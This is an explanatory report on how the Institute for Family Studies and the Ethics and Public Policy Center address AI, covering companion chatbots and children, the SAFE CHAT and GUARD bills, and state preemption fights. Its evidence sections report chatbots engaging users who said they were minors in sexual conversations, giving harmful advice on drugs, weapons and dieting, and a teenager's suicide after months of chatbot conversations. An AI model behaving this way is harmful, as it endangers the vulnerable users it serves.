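# The Institute for Family Studies and the Ethics and Public Policy Center on AI

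## Who are the two institutes, and why do they treat AI as a family question?

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) and the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC) are American think tanks of the social-conservative right, the part of the conservative movement that cares most about marriage, religion and raising children. In the early 2020s both campaigned for state laws on pornography sites and social media. Since 2025 they have also pressed for laws on artificial intelligence (AI), above all on chatbots that children treat as friends. People at both institutes opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Their position is awkward because President Trump, whom many social conservatives support, has made American dominance in AI a national goal. The two institutes share authors and much of their reasoning, but their leading voices on technology, Michael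 Toscano at IFS and Clare Morell at EPPC, differ in what they emphasize.

IFS is based in Charlottesville, Virginia, and studies marriage, family life and child well-being. Brad Wilcox, a sociologist at the University of Virginia, founded it. Its AI work is part of the Family First Technology Initiative, which Toscano directs as a senior fellow; until 2025 he was also the institute's executive director. His colleagues include the policy analyst Jared Hayden and, since the first half of 2026, Daniel Cochrane, who came from the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank in Washington. Toscano introduced Cochrane in *5 Questions With Family Studies* as a senior fellow working on AI and data governance. The group was still publishing on AI in the autumn of 2026, when Hayden, Toscano and Burchfiel (2026) reported a new poll in *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1*.

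EPPC is a Washington institute that covers a much wider range of issues. Ernest W. Lefever founded it in 1976, and it took in $8.45 million in 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ethics and Public Policy Center*. Its stated purpose is to apply the Jewish and Christian traditions to law, culture and politics. EPPC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), by its president, Ryan T. Anderson, and his staff, lists 34 active scholars and gives most of its space to abortion, fertility treatment, gender and religious liberty, with two pages on technology. Morell was still a fellow at EPPC and director of its Technology and Human Flourishing Project in mid-2026, according to her publisher's author page, Penguin Random House's *Clare Morell*. She previously worked in the White House Counsel's Office and as an adviser to Attorney General Bill Barr, according to an older Federalist Society profile, also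 titled *Clare Morell*. Chloe Lawrence, a former Senate press secretary, joined her in 2025 and was still a policy analyst at EPPC in May 2026, according to her Daily Signal contributor page, *Chloe Lawrence*.

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to form a continuing personal relationship with its user, such as that of a friend, partner or mentor. People also confide in general-purpose chatbots, and in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), the state legislature's staff concluded that the distinction between companions and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship matters little for policy. Age verification means checking that a user is an adult, for example through an identity document or a bank account, rather than asking their age. A model bill is a draft law that an advocacy group offers to legislators to adopt or adapt. Preemption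 occurs when federal law overrides state law.

### From pornography sites to chatbots

Toscano told Bullivant in *Putting Family First in Technology*, an interview on the IFS site, that the institute came to the subject through a 2019 event in Richmond, Virginia. Several dozen mothers told him and Wilcox that the biggest threat to their families was their children's addiction to electronic devices. In August 2022, IFS and EPPC published a policy brief calling for legislation on social media, pornography sites and smartphones. Toscano wrote in *The Myth of Technological Neutrality*, a 2024 essay in First Things, that more than a dozen state laws followed within two years, and that one governor signed a bill nine months after the brief appeared. He joked that he would gladly take the credit, but he thought the speed reflected a general end of deference to the technology companies.

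According to EPPC, by the end of 2025 Morell's model bills had contributed to age-verification laws for pornography sites in 25 states and to laws in 10 states that require a parent's consent before a child can use social media. IFS says it contributed to several dozen state laws and played a leading part in drafting model bills for app stores and smart devices. The two tallies surely overlap, since the institutes worked in the same coalition.

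The Supreme Court then removed the main legal doubt in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), upholding by six votes to three a Texas law, H.B. 1181, that makes pornography sites check ages. Wilcox, the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, and others had filed a brief supporting the law. The majority held that states may require proof of age to view material that is obscene for minors. The ruling helps the case for age checks on chatbots but doesn't settle it, because most of what a chatbot writes to a teenager is not obscene in that sense.

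Both institutes also learned from those years to act early. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and Toscano told Bullivant that courts had read it so broadly that the companies were immune from nearly everything. Parents and states then spent decades trying to regain ground. He saw the moratorium as a repeat of that mistake, this time at the start of an industry's life. That is a large part of why people who had worked on smartphones moved to AI so quickly.

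### Toscano: the family and its rival

Toscano's thinking starts from two media critics, Neil Postman and Marshall McLuhan, whom he read while living in New York when smartphones were arriving. He took from them the view that no technology is neutral. He believes each one gives some people power over others, and that the first question to ask about it is what kind of people it turns its users into.

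He sets out the policy implications most fully in an essay with Jon Askonas, a political scientist at the Catholic University of America. Askonas and Toscano (2025) begin *Technology for the American Family* by asking why the United States, Saudi Arabia, Norway and China all struggle with marriage and birth rates despite their different cultures and economies. They attribute the problem to the technology these countries share, from the car and the contraceptive pill to automation and social media. The inference is hasty, since the countries also share longer schooling and the move to cities, though Askonas and Toscano could answer that technology drove those changes too.

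They tell the history in three stages, using the Greek word for household, *oikos*. Families once made cloth, candles and food at home, so that husband, wife and children needed one another's work. Factories then took production away and left the home as a place of consumption. Now the internet and small automated machines are bringing some work back, through remote jobs and home businesses, and here they see an opening for policy. Askonas and Toscano want government to clear away restrictions on home production and to favour remote work within the United States. They cite IFS research in which women who work remotely were about 40% more likely to be having children than women who work in person. (Women who want children may also look for remote jobs, which would produce the same figure.)

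They would slow the adoption of new machines that threaten jobs that support marriages. Truck driving is their main example, because working-class men who drive trucks marry at higher rates than those who work in shops, restaurants or health care. They concede that nobody has yet shown whether good jobs lead to marriage or marriage leads to good jobs. Still, they argue that suddenly laying off large numbers of drivers would wreck families, and they borrow a remedy from the economist David Ricardo, a gradually shrinking tax on the new industry. The tax is meant to give people time to adjust, even if the old trade is bound to disappear.

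The idea that the pace of change is a political choice comes from Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who wrote *The Great Transformation* (1944). Polanyi argued that the state built England's market society by siding with merchants against people who held older rights, and that society pushed back with factory laws, tariffs and trade unions. He called these two processes a "double movement". In *How Trump Can Save the Future*, a Compact essay written after the moratorium's defeat in July 2025, Toscano applies the scheme to AI, with the federal government driving the first movement through its AI Action Plan of the same month, and parents, workers and churches driving the second. The split divides the Republican Party.

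Toscano wants the two sides to bargain inside the administration; he does not conclude that Trump should stop AI. He proposes a working group on technology and the family, a council that joins the White House's science and faith offices, and a committee on trucking that includes managers, drivers and unions. Polanyi's history explains well why a reaction arrives, but it is less useful for deciding which of the reaction's demands are sound. Toscano mostly bases that judgment on his view of the family.

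That view has a religious source. Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of doctrine on work, property and the family, holds that the economy exists to serve people. Askonas and Toscano quote Pope John Paul II's 1981 letter on work, in which the pope calls technology man's ally but warns that it can become almost his enemy when it replaces him or takes away his reason to be creative and responsible. Toscano emphasizes that the family bears and raises people, and so in the Compact essay he describes Silicon Valley and the family as "rival claimants to the future".

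Chatbots compete directly with the family, because they offer a child what parents, brothers and friends offer. Toscano made this case in May 2026 in *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family (with Michael Toscano)*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and has made a grant to IFS. Besides raising complaints about sexual content and self-harm, he argued that a chatbot's "infinite patience", which sounds like a merit, can harm a child's growth. A brother gets bored and a mother has other things to do, so a child who lives with them has to learn to take turns.

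Toscano and Hayden (2025), in *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an IFS survey in which 25% of Americans aged 18 to 39 thought AI could replace real relationships. They see this as hopelessness and fear it will lower marriage and birth rates. But the survey measures people's expectations of AI rather than its effects on them. Virginia's legislative staff found documented emotional and relational harms correlated with chatbot use among both adults and minors, but also found that the scientific evidence on minors is limited. The claim about patience seems plausible, but for now it rests on a view of how children grow up rather than on evidence.

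### Morell: getting children out

Morell starts with the choices families make at home. Her book *The Tech Exit*, published in June 2025, is a guide for parents who want to keep smartphones and social media out of childhood altogether. She compares screens to an addictive drug rather than to sweets that a parent can ration. She thinks parental controls fail because they leave the addictive product in the child's hand, have gaps, and make the parent a full-time monitor of a device built to defeat monitoring. Because a child without a phone can end up alone among classmates who have them, she urges parents to find other families and give up the devices together.

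She objects on religious as well as practical grounds. She argues that these media put the self at the centre, where Christianity teaches people to put God and their neighbour. On this argument, even a perfectly safe social media feed would form a child badly.

Morell applied almost the same reasoning to chatbots. In *An addicting, isolating fantasy*, a June 2025 column for the Christian magazine WORLD, she told parents that the time to exit was now and asked government to support them by age-restricting chatbots "out of childhood". She wrote that children lack the maturity and discernment to handle such tools. Later that year, she and Lawrence turned the demand into a model bill, the SAFE CHAT Act.

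Toscano has been a little more hopeful about the companies. He and Askonas complained that parental controls usually feel like an afterthought, but they praised Meta, the owner of Instagram, for making a serious effort with its accounts for teenagers. They also thought pressure from lawmakers could lead firms to compete to give parents better oversight. Morell would probably not rely much on such competition.

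### What they agreed on, and what they asked of the White House

People at the two institutes had put their shared views in writing before either institute had written much about chatbots. *A Future for the Family* (Toscano, Morell and colleagues, 2025), published in the religious journal First Things on 29 January 2025, set out ten principles for a conservative technology policy. Askonas, Brad Littlejohn of EPPC and Emma Waters of Heritage co-wrote it. It had 28 signatories, according to Catholic News Agency's *Catholics back new pro-family agenda on technology and human flourishing*. They included Anderson and four other EPPC scholars, Wilcox of IFS, Heritage's president Kevin Roberts, and Spencer Cox, the governor of Utah.

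Only the third of the ten principles mentions AI by name. It would protect human sexuality from pornography, deepfakes, sex robots and "AI sexual companions". The first two support healing disease but oppose pursuing radical life extension or hastening death, and they favour natural conception and birth over techniques that bypass them. The fourth and fifth would free childhood from social media and smartphones and oppose products designed for compulsive use. The sixth and seventh would give citizens ownership of their data and favour things that people can repair themselves. Under the eighth, machines should add to human skill, and automation should not outrun retraining. The ninth calls for reviving the household economy, and the tenth covers crewed spaceflight, rewilding parts of the American West and ending subsidies for lab-grown meat. Together, the principles show why their authors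 see chatbots as one more case of a long trend, in which a technology first assists some part of family life and then replaces it.

Even then, the two leaders differed slightly in tone. In the Institute for Family Studies' press release, *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025), Toscano invited the industry to work with the family, as the one institution that could give it a future. Morell spoke of governing technology so that it would not undermine or supplant the family.

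The difference is clearer in what each sent to the White House when it asked the public, in early 2025, what its AI Action Plan should contain. Toscano and Hayden answered for IFS with five recommendations:

1. Create a President's Council on Technology and the Family to advise the executive branch.
2. Make federal agencies assess how the AI research they fund affects marriage, parents' authority and household income, using questions from a 1999 appropriations act.
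3. Put people who understand families on the committees that steer federal AI research, and add family well-being to its benchmarks.
4. Renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme that lapsed in 2022, and add a counterpart for workers who lose jobs or hours to technology.
5. Protect minors from AI-generated sexual abuse images, from chatbots sold as friends or romantic partners, and from related harms.

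Much of this sets up ways to give advice, and Toscano and Hayden attach no penalty to a bad assessment. The fifth item is stricter than its title suggests. Under it, they say that sexual and romantic AI companions should not come to market in the United States at all, which would apply to adults too.

In her comment, which EPPC reproduces in part, Morell argues that if AI matters for national security, the government should pay for it and govern it. Otherwise, she says, companies will fund the race by hooking consumers, as social media did, and the country will pay "with the brains of taxpayers' children". Her first request was that the administration work with Congress to make clear that Section 230 does not protect generative AI, so that people harmed by a product can sue its maker. She prefers lawsuits to many rules written in advance, because the threat of a suit makes companies take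 precautions but lets them choose which ones. In this respect she is closer to ordinary free-market conservatism than Toscano, whose councils, job programmes and union summits give the state a standing role in how fast the economy changes. She nearly always focuses on children, while Toscano also considers fathers and their jobs.

Neither institute rejects AI. Toscano and Hayden see "great promise" in it for bringing manufacturing back to America and making workers more productive, and they write that it will not inevitably weaken marriage. Morell wants the United States to lead in AI and thinks its use in medical diagnostics, farming, infrastructure, engineering and weapons deserves public money. All three want to be selective about how AI is used. Morell would steer investment away from romantic chatbots, and Toscano would judge a project by its effect on households.

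Cochrane has since taken IFS into data rights, a less familiar subject for it. *Building a Family-first Digital Economy* (Cochrane 2026), a summary of a policy paper he published on 31 August, argues that people produce nearly all data together. A family photograph or a message reveals something about several people at once, so a right that each person exercises alone does not protect the others. The 2025 statement asked for citizens to own their data, but Cochrane thinks individual rights often fail, as do top-down privacy rules. He proposes that Congress and the states let households, churches, small firms and other groups form Data Rights Associations. A technology company would have to bargain with them in good faith over what it collects, how it uses the data and what it pays, and a neutral arbitrator would settle any deadlock. The associations would owe their members duties of care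 and loyalty, and a regulator would certify them.

The arrangement resembles American labour law, with families in place of workers. The comparison is weakest on leverage, because workers can strike but a family cannot easily take back data that a company has already used to train an AI model. An association's strength would therefore depend almost entirely on the legal duty to bargain and on the arbitrator.

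## What do they want done about AI companions and children?

EPPC wants states to keep everyone under 18 off AI companions. Its model bill of October 2025, the SAFE CHAT Act, would require companies to check users' ages and let parents sue those that don't. IFS has asked the White House for similar limits, and has recently turned its attention to AI in schools.

### The evidence they cite

The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *Model Legislation* (2025), the summary that accompanies the bill, opens with the death of Sewell Setzer III. Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in early 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. The judge dismissed the suit in January 2026 and gave them 90 days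 to finalize the deal, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covers Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas also settled, and the court papers did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026).

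Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. EPPC quotes her as saying that she had spoken with parents across the country and that her son's case was not isolated. She also told the senators, as Futurism's *Safety Last* reported, "The goal was never safety. It was to win a race for profit." Her account of her son's case is firsthand, but it can't show how common such cases are. The addendum to the hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists an IFS survey on AI among the submitted statements.

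In her June 2025 column, Morell relied on a Wall Street Journal investigation of Meta's chatbots. The newspaper's testers found that the bots would hold sexual conversations with users who said they were minors, and sometimes escalated them. Such tests show what the bots will do when someone pushes them, but not how often children have such conversations. Meta has since closed its AI characters to teenagers unless a parent approves, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank.

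EPPC cites Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for children, for the finding that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion at least once. It adds that only 37% of parents know their child has used one. But four months earlier, Morell had reported that 37% of parents whose teenager had used any generative AI tool thought their child had done so. That figure covers all generative AI use, including asking ChatGPT about homework. Unless Common Sense found the same number twice, EPPC's summary wrongly applied it to AI companions.

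The 72% also looks high beside other research. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a staff report for the Virginia legislature, cites a 2025 Pew survey which found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots of any kind. The 72% may be higher because it includes teenagers who have tried a companion but don't use one. Many teenagers may also have counted an ordinary assistant as a companion.

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Lawsuits were one of several causes. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company also pointed to high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI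 Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Character.ai's app will probably survive. On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, in cash and other consideration, from a firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Under-18s' accounts will not go to the buyer, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and the bankruptcy court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. The sale includes 21 million user accounts, and state investigations and private suits continue, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

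### What the SAFE CHAT Act would do

Lawrence and Morell, in *The SAFE CHAT Act*, define a companion chatbot as one that simulates interpersonal interactions by doing four things:

1. using humanlike features, such as a distinct personality or voice, or a role such as friend, romantic partner, mentor, celebrity or adviser;
2. personalizing the conversation or encouraging continued use;
3. volunteering questions, topics or advice that go beyond a factual reply;
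4. discussing matters personal to the user.

The law joins the four with "and," so it covers only products that have all of them. It also applies only to platforms with more than 10 million registered users worldwide.

The bill would require a covered platform to verify that anyone who opens an account is an adult, and would bar it from offering the service to minors. The platform could accept a driver's licence or other state ID, a government digital ID, a military ID, a bank account check, or any other commercially reasonable method that works reliably. Parents could not opt their children in, because the bill voids any waiver a parent signs. This is stricter than the social media laws EPPC has promoted, which let a child join with a parent's consent.

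Whoever checks a user's age must not keep identifying information once the user has access, "except as necessary for ongoing age verification compliance". In its summary, EPPC leaves out that exception and says companies must delete everything. How much the exception allows depends on what a company can persuade a court it needs to keep.

If a minor got an account anyway, the contract would be void, whether or not the company knew the user's age. This matters mostly because these contracts contain arbitration clauses, which keep disputes out of court. With the contract void, a family could take the company to court.

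The state attorney general could investigate knowing or reckless violations and sue under the state's consumer-protection law. Minors and parents could also sue, even over a negligent violation, and could claim for emotional distress. If the violation was knowing or reckless, a family that won would get its actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater. A consistent pattern of such conduct could also bring punitive damages. EPPC's summary simplifies this to a recommended $10,000 per incident.

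The bill gives platforms a broad defence. A platform is not liable if it used reasonable means and efforts to comply, given the technology and data it had. If a teenager got past a company's decent age check with his father's licence, the company would probably not be liable. The bill also creates no liability where federal law protects a platform, so it leaves open whether Section 230 covers chatbots, which Morell wants Congress to settle.

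### Three products under the bill

A role-play app with 20 million registered users would have to check ages and turn minors away if its characters act as friends or partners, remember earlier chats, ask unprompted how the user's day went and talk about the user's troubles. Such an app would meet all four parts of the definition and pass the size threshold.

If the same app had only 2 million users, it would be no safer for a child, but the bill would not apply (unless, perhaps, the app belonged to a larger company that also offers the service). A teenager whom the big app refuses could switch to the small one. The threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance, but it is hard to reconcile with EPPC's claim that these products are inherently harmful to children.

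A general assistant with a memory and a persona is the harder case. Suppose it has a name and a warm manner, remembers that the user has exams coming, suggests what to ask next, and responds with sympathy when the user mentions a break-up. The bill's definition, read literally, covers this assistant. Yet EPPC's summary says the bill is limited to companions "as opposed to general purpose chatbots", and gives ChatGPT and Grok as examples of multipurpose products. The summary separates the two by whether a company built the product to form a relationship, a test the bill does not contain. A company could still argue that its assistant does not "simulate interpersonal interactions", and a court might agree.

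An exemption for internet service providers and their affiliates, search engines and cloud providers complicates this further. If it protects whole companies and not just those services, Google, Microsoft and Amazon could offer any companion they liked, since all three sell cloud computing. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, might also be exempt because SpaceX sells internet access.

Even a clean exclusion for general assistants could leave children exposed to some of the same risks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, according to JCOTS. The Virginia staff trace the risks to the underlying technology and to design features found in both companions and general assistants. If they are right, the bill is better policy read literally than as EPPC describes it.

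EPPC also wrote, incorrectly, on 29 October 2025 that no legislation on companions had "yet been signed into law". California's SB 243, which ITIF dates to 14 October, requires companion platforms to refer suicidal users to crisis services, report each year on those referrals, and remind minors every three hours to take a break. EPPC was probably thinking of bans. Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed AB 1064, which ITIF describes as a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s. EPPC called the veto a missed chance at the nation's first law protecting children from these chatbots.

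### Would the courts allow it?

The First Amendment is the main legal obstacle. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws survive this test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest and not burden much more speech than necessary.

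EPPC makes two arguments for the easier test. The first is that the bill regulates features, since it defines a companion by how it engages people rather than by what it can produce. The bill's text only partly supports this. Personas and personalization are design choices, but someone has to read what a chatbot wrote to tell whether it goes beyond "a factual response" or discusses matters "personal to the user", and a company's lawyers would surely raise that objection first.

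The second argument rests on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 ruling that upheld age checks on pornography sites under intermediate scrutiny. EPPC quotes the Court's statement that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". But the ruling applies only to material that is obscene for minors. Minors have a right to most other speech, and in 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Court struck down California's ban on selling them violent video games. So *Paxton* would help most with a narrower law against sexual role-play. To defend the rest of the bill, EPPC needs its first argument to succeed, and if it does, intermediate scrutiny applies even without *Paxton*. EPPC writes only that the ruling "could" persuade courts.

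ITIF also objects that a ban closes off a large body of speech to minors, and to adults who have no ID or won't give up their anonymity. *Paxton* weakens the objection about adults but does not resolve the one about minors.

### Age checks, lost benefits and parents

ITIF opposes both age checks for all users and bans for minors. On privacy, it argues that ID checks make people reveal who they are to use an ordinary service. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute adds in *False GUARD* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that stores of identity data attract hackers. EPPC's answer is the rule against keeping the data, which is a fair but limited answer because it depends on that loosely worded exception.

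ITIF also thinks a ban would take away something useful. It cites a Stanford finding that one in eight adolescents seeks mental-health advice from chatbots, and notes that much of rural America is short of mental-health professionals. In reply, EPPC cites Common Sense Media's tests, in which companions gave children harmful information about drugs and weapons and engaged them in sexual interactions. Morell makes a similar complaint about chatbots sold as tutors, citing a Forbes investigation in which they gave dangerous dieting advice and recipes for fentanyl. Toscano would presumably object even to the comfort chatbots offer, since he thinks a child needs people who sometimes run out of patience. Nobody seems to know how many children companions help and how many they hurt. JCOTS found little evidence of a general causal link between design features and harm, but recommended legislation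 anyway, because some users had suffered extreme harm and voluntary commitments had largely failed with social media.

Each side also claims to speak for parents. EPPC argues that parents now have the nearly impossible job of finding and closing every route to a companion, and that the companies should do it instead. ITIF replies that parents know how mature their own children are and should decide. The bill conflicts with EPPC's rhetoric about parents, since a parent who thought a companion would help a lonely 17-year-old could not permit it. ITIF instead proposes a "child flag." A parent would mark a device once as belonging to a child, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block that content. This would spare parents from having to close each route themselves, without collecting anyone's ID. It would not help children whose parents never set the flag,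 or who borrow a friend's phone. Morell also distrusts parental controls generally.

Barkley argues that a ban could also become outdated quickly. On KORA, a benchmark for child safety, ChatGPT's score rose from 37% for a model released in May 2024 to 71% for one released in March 2026. That is real progress, but the newer model still fails often. In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to help, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). That advocacy group prefers a third option, which is to legally require companies to test for foreseeable harm to minors and prevent it.

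### State laws and the GUARD Act

States acted quickly, but mostly not as EPPC proposed. According to JCOTS, 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and ten of the new laws had provisions for minors. Several require crisis referrals, as California's SB 243 does. ITIF names Michigan and Oklahoma as states with proposed age-verification rules for chatbots, but does not link either proposal to EPPC's model. It is unclear whether any state has used the SAFE CHAT text.

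The federal GUARD Act is the closest measure to EPPC's proposal. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it with co-sponsors from both parties on 28 October 2025, the day before EPPC published its model. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, as Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* reported, and sent an amended text to the full Senate on 11 May 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) includes both the original and amended texts.

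| | SAFE CHAT Act | GUARD Act as introduced | GUARD Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Companions | All chatbots | Companions |
| Closed to under-18s | Companions | Companions | Companions |
| Size threshold | Over 10 million registered users | None | None |
| Who can sue | State attorney general, minors, parents | US attorney general; states for injunctions | US attorney general; states for injunctions |
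| Money at stake | At least $10,000 for a knowing or reckless violation | Up to $100,000 per violation | Up to $250,000 per violation |

The amendment addressed part of Barkley's criticism. The original definition covered any chatbot with "adaptive, human-like responses" that was designed to facilitate interpersonal or emotional interaction, and he had objected that this would include a maths tutor that encouraged its pupils. Under the new definition, the chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It must also express attachment, take part in emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. A maths tutor is probably no longer covered. The role-play app with 2 million users is covered, because the bill sets no minimum number of users. The general assistant that consoles a user after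 a break-up remains a borderline case.

The amended bill would also fine companies up to $250,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to harm themselves. It would leave in place any state law at least as protective. A version in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), still had the broad definition when its sponsors introduced it on 30 April. Congress had not enacted either bill by late November, when Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to guard against harm to children.

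EPPC's summary refers to federal proposals only in general terms and takes no position on the GUARD Act. The bill includes the age limit Morell wants but does not give parents a right to sue, and she trusts lawsuits by parents more than detailed rules. It would also fall short for IFS because it leaves adults free to use sexual and romantic companions, which Toscano and Hayden asked to keep off the market entirely.

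### AI in schools

IFS's newest demand concerns AI in the classroom. In early September 2026, New York City banned AI through eighth grade for the school year and blocked companion chatbots in every grade, and Los Angeles prohibited student use of AI in all grades. A week later, Hayden and colleagues reported that 75% of parents supported a pause on AI in schools and 25% opposed it. The finding came from an IFS survey of 2,000 parents of school-age children, which YouGov conducted in July. Republicans backed the pause by about three to one. Support was almost as strong among Democrats, and significantly higher among independents than among Democrats. Among parents of high-school students, 72% were in favour. Support did not vary with parents' level of education.

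YouGov asked parents whether they were for or against "such a policy to pause the introduction of AI into schools". The article does not reproduce the description that "such a policy" refers to, and that description could have pushed the answers either way. The two figures add up to 100%, so apparently either parents could not say they were unsure or IFS left those answers out. A parent who wants to pause the introduction of AI may not want to remove what a school already uses, as Los Angeles did. The three-to-one margin across party lines would probably hold with a better question, but it is stronger evidence that parents are wary of AI in class than that they want a ban.

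## How did they oppose federal limits on state AI laws?

Between May 2025 and June 2026, Republicans in Congress and the White House made five attempts to limit state AI laws. IFS opposed them with polls, articles and a count of the laws states had enacted, though it said it could accept narrow preemption. People at EPPC also opposed the moratorium, and in June 2026 the White House briefed EPPC on a possible compromise. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI regulation.

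### The moratorium

The House passed the moratorium on 22 May 2025 as a short provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI. The Senate version let states keep regulating AI, but those that did would lose access to federal money for broadband and AI deployment. Tying the moratorium to funding also helped it meet the special budget rules that applied to the bill, which exclude provisions without a real fiscal effect.

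The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strike the moratorium, on an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The vote was a clear rejection of the moratorium, as Hung (2026) writes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, but the margin exaggerates how united the senators were. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise he had negotiated with Blackburn fell apart.

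Supporters of federal limits argued that the United States is competing with China and must develop AI as fast as it can. They also feared fifty different sets of rules. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours preemption, argues that even sensible requirements for audits or transparency become a burden when each state writes its own, and that exempting some categories of state law would only preserve the problem. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* argues for a temporary freeze to give Congress time to design a national framework. Supporters also pointed out that states could still enforce ordinary laws against fraud or discrimination, because the House text exempted laws that treat AI like anything else.

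In IFS's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, Toscano and Grant Bailey, a researcher at IFS, gave examples of state laws the moratorium would block. These were laws that make companies disclose that an AI companion is not human, laws against pornographic deepfakes, and a Utah law that they said bars mental-health chatbots from soliciting users with advertisements. The disclosure laws are their best example because such laws by nature apply only to AI, so an exemption for general laws would not have protected them.

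The other two examples are weaker. The House text also exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty, and most state laws against sexual deepfakes are criminal laws. Hayden describes a milder Utah rule in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), a later IFS survey of state laws. That rule requires the chatbots to label advertisements.

IFS had a better answer to the idea of a freeze. The moratorium contained no federal rules to replace the state ones, and it would not have required Congress to write any during the ten years. Toscano's warning about Section 230 applies here. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded in September 2025 that universal preemption was probably unnecessary to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Only Colorado had passed a sweeping law, and its leaders were already considering revisions. Carnegie did see a strong case for federal rules on how companies develop AI models,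 because model development is a national industry with national-security risks. Carnegie's view seems about right, and it means the case for preemption is weakest for the products IFS and EPPC worry about most.

### The June 2025 poll

On 18 June 2025, less than two weeks before the Senate vote, IFS had YouGov survey 763 people who had voted in 2024. YouGov asked whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Of those surveyed, 55% were opposed, 18% were in favour and 27% were not sure. Trump voters opposed it by a margin of more than 20 percentage points.

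The question includes no argument for either side, which avoids steering respondents but gives them little information. It leaves out China, the federal standard that supporters promised, and any state law the provision would block. Toscano and Bailey themselves wrote that Americans had been unaware of the provision when the House passed it. With more than a quarter unsure and only 36% strongly opposed, a serious campaign could have moved many people in either direction.

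The sampling error is about 3.5 points at best, which is nothing beside a gap of 37 points. It matters more for the subgroups. IFS reported that voters aged 18 to 34 opposed the moratorium by more than seven to one, but a ratio like that depends on how many supporters happen to turn up in a small group. In November, when IFS asked a similar question, the same age group was opposed by less than three to one. (IFS later gave the June sample as 1,000. Perhaps that was the whole sample, including people who had not voted.)

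The poll is decent evidence that voters' first reaction to the moratorium was negative. It doesn't show how they would have weighed the moratorium against a federal alternative, the choice Congress has faced more often since.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Within five months, Republicans were trying again to preempt state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that they were circulating new language. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was interested in adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes.

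IFS published another YouGov poll that week. According to IFS's *Poll*, 57% of voters opposed adding such a provision to "a military spending bill", 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. This wording is a little worse than June's, because some people may dislike attaching unrelated measures to a defence bill whatever they think of AI. IFS also oversold the result. Its highlights claimed majorities "across parties", but only a plurality of Trump voters were opposed (43%, with 25% in favour and 32% unsure). In IFS's press release, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), Toscano said that voters would not sacrifice the well-being of families and communities for technological progress.

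IFS often cites a third poll, from September 2025, in which 2,000 voters chose whether Congress should prioritize laws to make chatbots safer for children or laws to advance and subsidize the AI industry. They chose child safety by nine to one. The result is little evidence of their views on preemption, because a person could want both safer chatbots and a single national standard.

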